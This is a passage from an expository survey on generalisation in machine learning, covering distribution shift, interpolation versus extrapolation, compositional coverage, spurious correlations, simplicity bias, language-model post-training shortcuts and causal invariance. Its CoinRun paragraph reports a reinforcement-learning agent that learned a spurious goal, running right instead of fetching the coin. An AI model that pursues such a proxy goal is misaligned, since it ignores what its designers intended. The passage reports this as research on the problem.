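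Computing λ requires labels from the test distribution, which are usually unavailable. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that without labelled test examples, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed given only covariate shift and a small distance, or only covariate shift and a small λ. The learner therefore needs some assumption about the unseen labels that comes from outside the data, as in the no-free-lunch theorems.

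### The dispute over convex hulls

An older definition of extrapolation uses geometry. The convex hull of a set of points in a plane is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them, and the idea extends to any number of dimensions. A prediction about a new point counts as interpolation if the point is inside the hull of the training points, and as extrapolation if it is outside. People often used to explain the success of neural networks by saying that they interpolate.

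*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that new points in high dimensions almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. It cites a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull, in the limit of large d, if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d training points. For d = 100 this threshold is about 11 trillion points, and even a small 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), the reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary.

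Balestriero and colleagues found the same thing in real images and in a trained network's internal representations of them. They took a standard image classifier's 512-dimensional representations of ImageNet photographs and kept a few dimensions at random. With 10 dimensions, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the million training images. With 20 dimensions it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Since such networks classify new photographs well, they conclude that being outside the hull is a poor predictor of failure, and they call for a better geometrical definition.

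The main critic is Bonnasse-Gahot (2022). *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* studies the internal activity of image classifiers using an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. The activity needed only a few dimensions, and fewer in better models. Most test images lay inside the hull in this compressed space, so the classifiers were interpolating by the same definition.

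Both findings can be true, because the hull depends on the coordinates. For example, no point in a set of points on a circle lies inside the hull of the others. But if we describe each point by its angle, a new point between two old ones has an angle between theirs, so predicting its label is interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They showed that data on a one-dimensional curve can still require exponentially many points if the curve winds through many dimensions, and they warned that common methods for reducing dimensions make extrapolation look like interpolation. Neither answer establishes which coordinates are right. The problem of grue arose from a similar freedom in choosing basic words.

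Bonnasse-Gahot also finds that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion, so the two sides agree on the more important point. Hull membership is certainly useless for formal logic, because a string of d bits is a corner of a d-dimensional cube, and no corner lies inside the hull of the other corners. By this criterion, a network trained on every pair of 10-bit numbers except one would have to extrapolate to the missing pair, and so would a network trained on only three pairs.

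### Coverage and the two-hop experiment

A more useful boundary for strings of symbols comes from Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. They start from the idea that a learner may treat two fragments of input as interchangeable if it has seen them behave alike. Here is an invented case with three training examples:

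- (Anna, mother, birthplace) → Leeds
- (Ben, aunt, birthplace) → Leeds
- (Anna, mother, employer) → hospital

The learner must answer (Ben, aunt, employer), which is not in the list. The fragments "Anna, mother" and "Ben, aunt" gave the same output in the one context they share, "birthplace". Replacing "Ben, aunt" with "Anna, mother" turns the new question into the third example, which gives the answer "hospital". This is correct if Anna's mother is Ben's aunt, but it may be wrong if they are two women who were both born in Leeds.

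The formal definition takes such coincidences into account by setting a threshold, k. Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent in a dataset if they share at least k contexts and have the same output in all the contexts they share. The dataset's k-coverage is the set of training inputs plus every input that can be reached from them by repeatedly replacing fragments with k-equivalent ones. The example above uses k = 1, which requires the least evidence. If the outputs are random choices among 50 symbols, two unrelated fragments agree in one shared context with probability 1/50, but in three with probability 1/125,000. If no training example mentions Carl, a question about him is outside the coverage for every k, because no replacement can introduce his name. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation by these replacements, so it cannot go outside the coverage.

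Their main experiment is a two-hop task, in which the answer requires two steps:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

In the invented case, f₁ finds the person and f₂ looks up a fact about her. Chang and colleagues' experiment used 50 symbols, and they filled in the tables for f₁ and f₂ at random, with 2,500 entries each. They marked 70% of the entries in each table as seen. About 61,000 different inputs use only seen entries, and they trained a small 8-layer transformer of the GPT-2 type on a random 10,000 of these, giving it only the inputs and final answers. One test set contained new combinations of seen entries, and a control set contained inputs that needed at least one unseen entry.

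Accuracy on the control set, which lay outside the coverage, stayed at chance (about 1 in 50) through 50,000 passes over the training data. Among new combinations of seen entries, the model soon learned to answer those covered with strong evidence (a high k), but improved slowly on those with weak evidence (a low k). With 5,000 training examples, every new combination was already in the 1-coverage, so an ideal learner that relied on a single shared context could have answered them all. The transformer needed about 20,000 examples to do so within a normal training time.

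No person or machine could have inferred the missing entries in a random table, because each entry is unrelated to the others. The model's failure outside the coverage is therefore weak evidence that it generalises poorly. Chang and colleagues chose random tables to exclude other ways of generalising. The model also often failed on new combinations of parts it had already seen, and this result is more informative because the data contained enough evidence to answer correctly.

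Chang and colleagues also prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a pattern matcher needs n^c examples to answer all combinations of seen entries, where n is the number of symbols and c = 2.5 − 0.5/k. For k = 2 the exponent is 2.25, so doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as much data. The measured exponents were 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters, 2.26 for one with 96 million and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. The data requirement therefore did not grow more slowly for larger models. These runs tested only combinations of seen entries and are not evidence about how large models behave outside the coverage.

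In one harder variant, x₂ affected the answer twice, once through f₁ and once directly. Two fragments with the same intermediate result are then interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂. With 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible inputs, the model still fell short of full accuracy after normal training, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better. Training on a chain of thought, with the intermediate result written out before the answer, helped but did not remove the problem. It also reduced the data needed for longer chains, lowering the exponent for a three-hop task from 2.58 to 1.76. Logical formulas often have the same structure as the harder variant. In A → (B → A), for example, the truth value of A matters in two places.

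Two other mechanisms can take a learner outside the coverage. One uses a general property of a function. If a learner has worked out that f₁(x, y) always equals f₁(y, x), it can answer a question about (Ben, Anna) after seeing only (Anna, Ben). The other reuses a single operation in several places. If f₁ and f₂ are the same function, the learner can use an entry in the second step that it has seen only in the first. The networks that Back de Luca and colleagues trained on single steps of addition rely on such reuse to add numbers that were not in their training data. Chang and colleagues offer the two mechanisms as a preliminary classification and did not test them. Both matter for logic because its rules apply to every formula of the right shape. Chang and colleagues observe that a pure pattern matcher could not infer from finitely many examples that negation works the same way for every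 well-formed statement.

### When extrapolation works

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how ordinary fully connected networks behave on numerical inputs outside their training data. The networks were built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that the output of very wide two-layer networks approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any fixed direction. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

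Suppose such a network has learned y = x² on inputs between −1 and 1, and continues beyond x = 1 in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, which is 2. At x = 3 it predicts 5, but the correct value is 9. At x = 10 it predicts 19 instead of 100. Xu and colleagues found that networks failed in this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, although they fitted all of them well within the training range.

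The same tendency helps if the true function is linear and the training data is varied enough. Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide two-layer network, given enough data, learns a linear function correctly everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In principle, 2d well-chosen examples are enough for d input dimensions. When they restricted some inputs to positive values or kept one constant, the errors outside the training data were much larger.

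Many useful functions are not linear, but designers can build the non-linear part into the network. The length of the shortest path to a point u in a road network satisfies

d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [d_(k−1)(v) + w(v, u)],

where w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u and k is the number of roads allowed. Xu and colleagues compared networks that add up the contributions of the neighbours with networks that take their minimum. The latter only have to learn the addition inside the brackets, which is linear, and they did much better on road networks with new sizes, shapes and lengths. On inputs similar to the training data, the choice made less difference. A good score on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that a network will extrapolate.

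The network extrapolated here because people had already built the hardest part of the rule, taking the minimum, into its inductive bias. The network did not learn that step from its data. Xu and colleagues say that such designs usually require knowledge of the problem or an extensive search over possible networks.

### Large language models

All these results depend on knowing what was in the training data, which outsiders do not know for most large language models. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, warn that test questions may have been in the training data, a problem known as data contamination. They cite a finding by Li and Flanigan that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on tests published before its release and much worse on tests published afterwards. Companies also update their models partly using conversations with users,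 so a test can enter the training data after its first use.

Publishing the training text would help with contamination, but it would not fully settle what lies outside the distribution. Researchers could search the text for a test question word for word, but they would still have to decide whether a translation or the same problem with other numbers counts as new. No definite probability distribution produced the text of the internet, so there is often no fact about whether an unseen sentence had zero probability. Ilievski and colleagues mention perplexity as one substitute, which is high when a model gives a text low probability. But an ordinary sentence can have low perplexity even if nobody has written it before. Coverage is exact, but Chang and colleagues define it only for inputs of a fixed length with known correct answers, and nobody can yet compute it for free text.

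Researchers can avoid the problem by training models from scratch on data they control, as Chang and colleagues did and as the DataAlchemy project does for chains of reasoning. But such models are small and lack the broad training that might make other mechanisms available. Researchers can also give a commercial model questions written after its training ended. This makes copying unlikely, but a new question may still be a familiar problem with different names.

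The classical theory did not consider in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Ilievski and colleagues call this ability remarkable but add that what the model takes from the context often remains implicit. In-context learning changes how shifts are classified, because the prompt is part of the input. A fixed spam filter would fail if the task changed to catching hoaxes, but a user can tell a language model in its prompt to look for hoaxes instead. The shift is then a new input, perhaps a new combination of familiar parts, rather than a changed relation between input and label. Likewise, if a prompt included the missing entry from one of Chang and colleagues' random tables, the question would become answerable in principle, though their experiments did not include such prompts.

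Examples in a prompt can fit several rules, just as training examples can. If a prompt introduces an operation ◇ with only the examples 0 ◇ 0 = 0 and 2 ◇ 2 = 4, ◇ could be addition or multiplication. Stating the rule in words removes this ambiguity, but the model must still apply the rule correctly, and it learned to follow stated rules from its training data. Nothing guarantees that this ability extends to every rule. A tester can at least invent a rule that is very unlikely to be in any training text and state it in full, so that missing information cannot explain a wrong answer.

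## Spurious correlations and why learners adopt them

A learner can receive all the information a task requires and still base its answers on the wrong part of it. Suppose someone trains an image classifier to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The animal's shape always gives the right answer. But Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that such a classifier also relies on the background, so its accuracy drops drastically on photographs of cows in deserts and camels in meadows.

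### What makes a correlation spurious

A correlation is spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. To apply this definition, one has to say which changes count. Nagarajan and colleagues do so with a set 𝔻 of distributions that the classifier might encounter. They then consider the rule with the smallest worst-case error,

h\* = argmin over h of [max over D in 𝔻 of L_D(h)],

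where L_D(h) is the error rate of rule h on distribution D. They call the features that h\* uses invariant and all other features spurious. If 𝔻 contains the training photographs and also photographs with the backgrounds exchanged, h\* uses shape alone, because a rule that followed the background would make many errors on one of the two.

A cue that agrees with the label 60% of the time, both in training and everywhere else, is weak but not spurious, because its relationship to the label is stable. A cue that agrees with every training label can still be spurious if that agreement does not hold elsewhere.

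Chance produces a different kind of misleading cue. If a learner has ten labelled examples and a thousand irrelevant yes/no features, with every value decided by a coin toss, on average about one feature will match all ten labels. A second sample from the same source would almost certainly expose this coincidence, but it would not expose a spurious correlation, because the circumstances that produced the correlation would still be in place. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a system that searches text datasets for suspicious patterns, retests each pattern on held-out data. This removes flukes but cannot show whether the remaining patterns hold under other conditions.

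Spurious correlations often come from confounding, in which a common cause produces both the cue and the label. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of AI agents that store past experience in memory, gives the example of a simulated household task in which the agent must heat something. The agent retrieves memories that mention a microwave, and the correct action is also to go to the microwave. The type of task causes both, so an agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved memory mentions one.

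*The Trap of Trajectory* calls any association spurious if it does not reflect a causal relationship. This is a stricter standard than requiring only that the association hold under new conditions. For example, low pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. The barometer does not cause the storm, but forecasts based on it work in any town, although they go wrong if someone carries it up a mountain. A confounded cue can therefore be reliable under all the conditions that matter to its user.

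Selection can also create a correlation without any common cause, an effect statisticians call collider bias. An archive that keeps a photograph only if it is sharp or shows a rare animal will contain no blurred pictures of common animals. Within the archive, blur predicts rarity, although neither affects the other.

The background of a photograph can be legitimate evidence about the animal in it. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the shape fits a cow and a camel equally well. If cows and camels are equally common, and grass appears behind 95% of the cows and 5% of the camels, then an animal on grass has a 95% probability of being a cow. In a zoo that keeps both animals on grass, the grass would not help to distinguish them. Whether the background is legitimate or spurious evidence therefore depends on where the classifier is used, which the training photographs do not show.

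A learner can reasonably use grass as evidence of which animal is in a picture, even though the grass is not part of the animal, just as trackers use footprints. It errs when it gives the grass more weight than a clearly visible camel.

Formal logic has no such borderline cases, because a logical rule has to work on every input. A cue such as formula length is therefore spurious if it gives the wrong answer on even one input.

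### When the spurious cue is the better predictor

Sometimes the best possible predictor on the training distribution relies on a spurious cue. Suppose all the photographs are blurred enough that the shape points to the right animal only 90% of the time, both in training and elsewhere. The background points to the right animal 95% of the time in training but only 5% of the time elsewhere. The two animals are equally common, and for each animal the errors of the two cues are independent.

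| Shape | Background | Share of cases in training | Share of cases elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| right | wrong | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| wrong | right | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | 9.5% |

The cues conflict in 14% of the training cases, and the background is right in 68% of those conflicts. The best predictor for the training distribution therefore follows the background when the cues conflict, and gives the answer both suggest when they agree. This means it always follows the background, so it scores 95% in training and 5% elsewhere. A predictor that used only the shape would score 90% in both places.

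More data from the same source would only confirm that the background is the better cue. The learner has made no mistake by the standard of statistical learning, and switching to the more stable rule would double its training error from 5% to 10%.

The learner's confidence is misleading too. In training, shape and background agree in 86% of all cases and are both right in 85.5%, so when they agree, the learner should give its answer a probability of 99.4%. Elsewhere, they agree in 14% of all cases and are both right in only 4.5%, so the answers it gives with 99.4% confidence are right less than a third of the time.

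### Why a perfect cue can lose

This explanation does not cover clear photographs, in which the shape always indicates the correct label and the background adds no information. Classifiers rely on backgrounds even then, so something in the training process must favour the spurious cue.

One possible explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. In their synthetic data, a simple feature was a number that was positive for one label and negative for the other. A complex feature was a number that fell into five or seven separate bands, which alternated between the two labels. Either kind of feature predicted the label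 perfectly.

Shah and colleagues tested which features a network had learned to use by replacing the values of some features with values from randomly chosen examples. Scrambling the one simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Scrambling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

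The results were similar with images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car for one label, and a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard image classifiers learned to use only the digit. One of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained to tell the vehicles apart without digits.

In another experiment, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features could give 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples from the training distribution. They fitted between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples, presumably by memorising many of the exceptions. Unlike in the two-cue example, a rule with higher average accuracy was available.

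Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features are often simple, which would explain why networks adopt them. They built their datasets to contain a simple feature and complex ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such work had to use partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and they supply a rigorous one for networks with one hidden layer. Simplicity bias may also do harm when the data contain no shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model can do worse on one group of examples in balanced data because that group is more complex for it. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the success of general-purpose learners to a preference for simplicity, but the same preference misleads a learner when the simplest rule that fits the data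 is wrong.

In gradient starvation, one feature can keep a network from learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term and describes how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. With the logarithmic loss also used in language models, an example changes the network's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Suppose a network learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and this raises p from 0.5 to 0.99 for a picture of a cow on grass. The factor 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the picture then contributes only a fiftieth as much to learning the cow's shape as it did at the start.

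Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a small network on two classes of points in a plane that interlock like crescents. The network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network trained on these points used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some points. Longer training, several common forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

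Pezeshki and colleagues also define starvation mathematically. If s_i is the strength of feature i in the data, and z_j\* is the trained network's response to feature j, then feature i starves feature j if

dz_j\* / d(s_i²) < 0,

that is, if strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a simplified model of very wide networks. They add that starvation can be useful. If the strong feature remains reliable in use, the network is better off for not having learned weaker features that might only fit noise.

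### Two skews in the data

Nagarajan and colleagues looked for reasons a learner would use a spurious cue even when the right cue is perfect and simple and the spurious one is imperfect. Suppose two numbers describe each photograph, where x₁ is 1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and x₂ is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. A linear classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and classifies the photograph as a cow if the result is positive. The maximum-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the correct direction. A cow on grass requires w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and a cow on sand requires w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the classifier does not use the background, even if only one cow in a million stands on sand.

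Real classifiers do not behave this way, and Nagarajan and colleagues give two reasons, one of which they call geometric skew. The shape of an animal in a real photograph is not a single number, and a classifier generally needs larger weights to fit more examples by shape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it needs shape weights with a total length of 10 to fit every photograph, but only 3 to fit the few exceptions, the cows on sand and camels on grass. Now give the background a weight of 1. The background then gives each ordinary photograph a score of 1 and each exception a score of −1. The shape weights must add 2 to raise the exceptions to 1, which takes a length of 6. If these shape weights don't lower the scores of the ordinary photographs, the total length is √(6² + 1²), or about 6.1, which is less than 10. The classifier with the smallest weights therefore uses the background for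 most photographs and shape for the exceptions.

The other reason, statistical skew, concerns training time. In the version with two numbers, the ideal classifier ignores the background. Suppose that 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground, gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, and the loss is e^(−s), where s is the score in the correct direction. The first step increases the background weight by 0.9 times as much as the shape weight. The background weight then settles near ½ ln 19, or 1.47, where the effects of the ordinary and exceptional photographs on it cancel. The shape weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time, so growing from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5.

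At w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 1.47, the classifier gets all four combinations of animal and ground right. But a half-hidden camel on grass, with a shape value of −0.2, scores −1 + 1.47 = 0.47, so the classifier labels it a cow.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in the easy tasks they consider, linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature if the data have neither skew. They also found that both skews affected neural networks trained on modified image datasets. Their analysis is the most complete of the three because it identifies when a perfect cue is enough and when it isn't. But it assumes the right cue is perfect and easy to separate from the background, which is rarely true of real photographs.

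### Four well-known failures

Some of the best-known failures come from training data with few or no exceptions to the spurious correlation. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto other backgrounds. The task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard classifier, already trained on other images, reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

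The classifier had labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues penalised large weights heavily enough to prevent this perfect fit, average accuracy remained at 95.7%, but accuracy on the worst combination fell to 21.3%. The classifier seems to have learned the background rule and memorised many of the exceptions, much as geometric skew would predict. Training methods that protect the worst group do better, but *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that most of them lose accuracy again if the mix of species within the smallest group changes.

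One failure in language involves entailment, which is whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers wrote much of the standard training data for this task and left accidental patterns in it. When one sentence contained all the words of another, the second often followed from the first, and words such as "never" were common in contradictions. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the first sentence contains all the words of the second. In half of the pairs, the second sentence does not follow from the first. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". The test is named after Clever Hans, a horse famous in 1904 for seeming to do arithmetic, but which was responding to its trainer's unconscious signals.

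BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored about 84% on ordinary test pairs after training on this task. On the HANS pairs without entailment, it was right less than 20% of the time in each of the three categories. A correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it, so Ravuru and Srivastava later edited sentences to remove a suspicious pattern without changing the correct answer, and measured how the model's probabilities changed. They confirmed that BERT relies on word overlap and negation words. In models trained to judge whether a review is positive or negative, they found no reliance on the candidate patterns in the data.

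In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs. Researchers had often taken the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another, so anything that identified the collection also predicted the diagnosis. The networks relied partly on markers at the edges of the images, such as the letters radiographers use to indicate left and right. On new images from the same collections, the networks ranked a random positive image above a random negative one more than 99% of the time. On images from other hospitals, the figure fell to about 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

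In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which in the usual levels is always at the far right end. Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 that an agent trained by reinforcement learning on such levels ignored the coin when they moved it. The agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before and ran to the right end. Its ability to play generalised to the new levels, but it had learned a spurious goal. Nothing in the training levels distinguished "get the coin" from "go right", just as no sample without a tie distinguishes "at least" from "greater than". Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failures.

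### Shortcuts in current language models

Language models acquire similar shortcuts in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models also learn accidental differences between these datasets. Much of the evidence comes from Tülu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose post-training data are public.

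Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to math problems with "I hope it is correct". Murray and colleagues traced this habit to more than 100,000 training examples. When a problem in these data had two numbered parts, the answer contained the phrase 93% of the time. They then trained new models on different amounts of these data, some with the phrase and some with it removed. Models whose post-training data lacked the phrase never produced it. The other models used it more often when trained on more examples with it, and less often when trained on more examples without it. The phrase is harmless, but the experiment is strong evidence that the correlation caused the habit, because the researchers changed the correlation and observed the effect on the trained models.

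The same mechanism can make a model reject true statements. One training dataset for Tülu 3 pairs about 250 false-premise questions, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that correct the premise. Tülu 3 learned to object to questions of this form even when the premise is true. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answers that he did not. Removing the false-premise questions from training, or adding similar questions with true premises, reduced the error.

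Murray and colleagues found comparable behaviour in commercial models from late 2025. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that the sum was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. It answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 repetitions, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The model could evidently do the addition, since it gave the right result, but whether it asserted a true equation depended on the wording of the question. The training data of Claude Haiku 4.5 are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can trace this error to its source as Murray and colleagues did for Tülu 3.

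Such cues also affect reasoning. Murray and colleagues kept the meaning of 1,500 logical questions but rewrote them in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, for which short answers are appropriate. Tülu 3 then wrote 70% less on average, often leaving out its reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model of similar size, was hardly affected, which suggests that Tülu 3's training data caused the drop.

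An agent's memory can be another source of spurious correlations. In one of the simulated environments in *The Trap of Trajectory*, a memory system raised a Qwen model's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 51.9% to 76.3%. In cases where an unrecorded common cause linked memories to actions, it also raised the share of spurious reasoning from 7.3% to 61.8%. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because an agent without a memory cannot be misled by one. The same matching process retrieves both helpful and misleading memories, so retrieving fewer of them would also reduce the benefit.

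In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied patterns that models infer from a prompt. They described 26 actions by members of one animal community, 18 of them desirable, and 13 actions by members of another, 9 of them desirable. The proportion of desirable actions was the same in both, but when nine language models had to pick a teammate, they chose the smaller community only 15% of the time on average. Human participants chose it 46% of the time.

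This is weaker evidence of error than it appears. Someone who starts by treating all proportions as equally likely should estimate the chance that the next action is desirable at 19/28, or 67.9%, for the larger community and 10/15, or 66.7%, for the smaller one. A slight preference for the larger community is therefore reasonable, and it can produce a large majority of answers when one community must be chosen. Mai and colleagues also tested a case where they lowered the proportion of desirable actions in the larger community until the smaller one was the better choice. Four models still chose the larger one in most cases. This preference is harder to defend, although the difference between the communities was again very small.

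### Where pretraining and scale helped

Pretraining on large amounts of text has reduced the use of some shortcuts. Meta's 2019 model RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not rely on the patterns associated with contradiction that misled BERT.

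Lifu Tu and colleagues found in 2020 that such gains in pretrained models come from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. When these examples were scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. Pretraining apparently helps a model generalise from a few exceptions, so it cannot help when the training data contain none.

Larger models do not reliably avoid shortcuts either. Murray and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, trained on the same examples in the first stage of post-training. The smallest version followed the accidental patterns most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them. In Mai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 was close to neutral when choosing between two companies that differed only in the amount of information about them, while the older GPT-3.5 almost always chose the larger one.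 But the models were also asked to rate how strongly two ambiguous events were connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". GPT-5.2 gave an average rating of 6.24 and GPT-3.5 gave 4.44.

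## Causal knowledge and invariance as remedies

Someone who knew the causes behind a set of data could predict which correlations would still hold when conditions change. Several proposed remedies for spurious correlations therefore use the theory of causation or look for correlations that stay the same wherever the data come from.

### Three levels of causal question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) summarises the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of questions about the world into three levels. Questions of association concern what we can infer from an observation, such as whether someone with a symptom has a disease. Questions of intervention concern what would happen if someone acted, such as if a shop doubled a price. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Pearl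 writes P(y | x) for the probability of y among cases where we see x, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability if someone intervenes to set x.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example of a harmful drug that looks helpful in observational data. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to some disease. The drug helps them but is fatal to everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with a certain symptom, which only resistant patients have. As a result, 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone had to take it, only the resistant 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it.

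At the third level, one can ask what share of the patients who died without the drug would have lived with it. In this model, about 2% would have. No experiment could measure that share directly, because nobody can go back and treat a patient who has died. Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate it because they know the full structural causal model, which computes each variable from its causes and random background factors. To model an intervention, they replace the formula for one variable with a constant and leave the other formulas unchanged.

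### One table, three mechanisms

Suppose a box has a red lamp and a green lamp, and each minute each lamp is either on or off. Both are on 40% of the time, both are off 40% of the time, only red is on 10% of the time, and only green is on 10% of the time. The lamps therefore agree 80% of the time, and a visitor who sees that red is on can bet that green is on too and win four times out of five. At least three mechanisms inside the box could produce these figures. In the table, a lamp that "copies 80% of the time" does the opposite the other 20% of the time.

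| Inside the box | Chance that green is on if someone holds red on | Chance that red is on if someone holds green on |
|---|---|---|
| Red is random, and green copies red 80% of the time | 80% | 50% |
| Green is random, and red copies green 80% of the time | 50% | 80% |
| A hidden timer is random, red always copies it, and green copies it 80% of the time | 50% | 50% |

Watching the lamps for longer does not help, because all three mechanisms always produce the same four percentages. The visitor can know the whole training distribution exactly and still not know what holding a lamp on would do. This differs from the problem of ties between random numbers, where the decisive inputs are too rare to appear in the sample. An hour of holding each lamp on in turn would show which mechanism is at work.

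Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is normal. For every structural causal model, there is another that produces the same observations but gives a different answer about some intervention. The warning that correlation does not imply causation is therefore a theorem, which *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states with the necessary qualification "absent assumptions". Even knowing the effects of every intervention does not determine all counterfactuals, except in special cases, such as when one lamp always copies the other exactly. The full result, called the causal hierarchy theorem, is that if one picks a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that a lower level settles every question at a higher one is zero.

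The absence of a correlation is an equally unreliable guide to what an intervention would do. In another of their examples, treatment and recovery are statistically independent, yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. The quarter of patients who would recover only if treated never receive the treatment.

Despite the theorem, observations can support causal inference when combined with causal assumptions. If the visitor knows that nothing inside the box acts on both lamps and that the green lamp never affects the red one, only the first mechanism remains possible. Like the inductive biases of ordinary learning theory, causal assumptions exclude hypotheses that the data cannot exclude.

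### Invariance across environments

People who do not know the mechanism may still have data from several places or times. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes using the differences between these environments. If 80% of the cows in pictures from one country stand on grass, and 90% in pictures from another, the link between cows and grass varies, but the link between cows and their shape does not. Developers usually shuffle their pictures together, which destroys this information.

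Their main example has three numbers. X₁ is random with variance s, Y is X₁ plus independent noise of variance s, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. So X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. The training data come from two environments, with s = 10 and s = 20. The best linear prediction of Y from both inputs is

(X₁ + s·X₂) / (s + 1).

The best prediction from X₁ and X₂ together relies almost entirely on X₂, whose weight changes from 0.91 in the first environment to 0.95 in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ itself in both environments. If someone sets X₂ to a million, the prediction that uses both variables will be far off, but the prediction from X₁ alone will be unaffected.

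Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, splits a network into a representation Φ, which turns inputs into features, and a final step w, which turns features into a prediction. It looks for

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where the same w is the best final step for Φ in every environment e.

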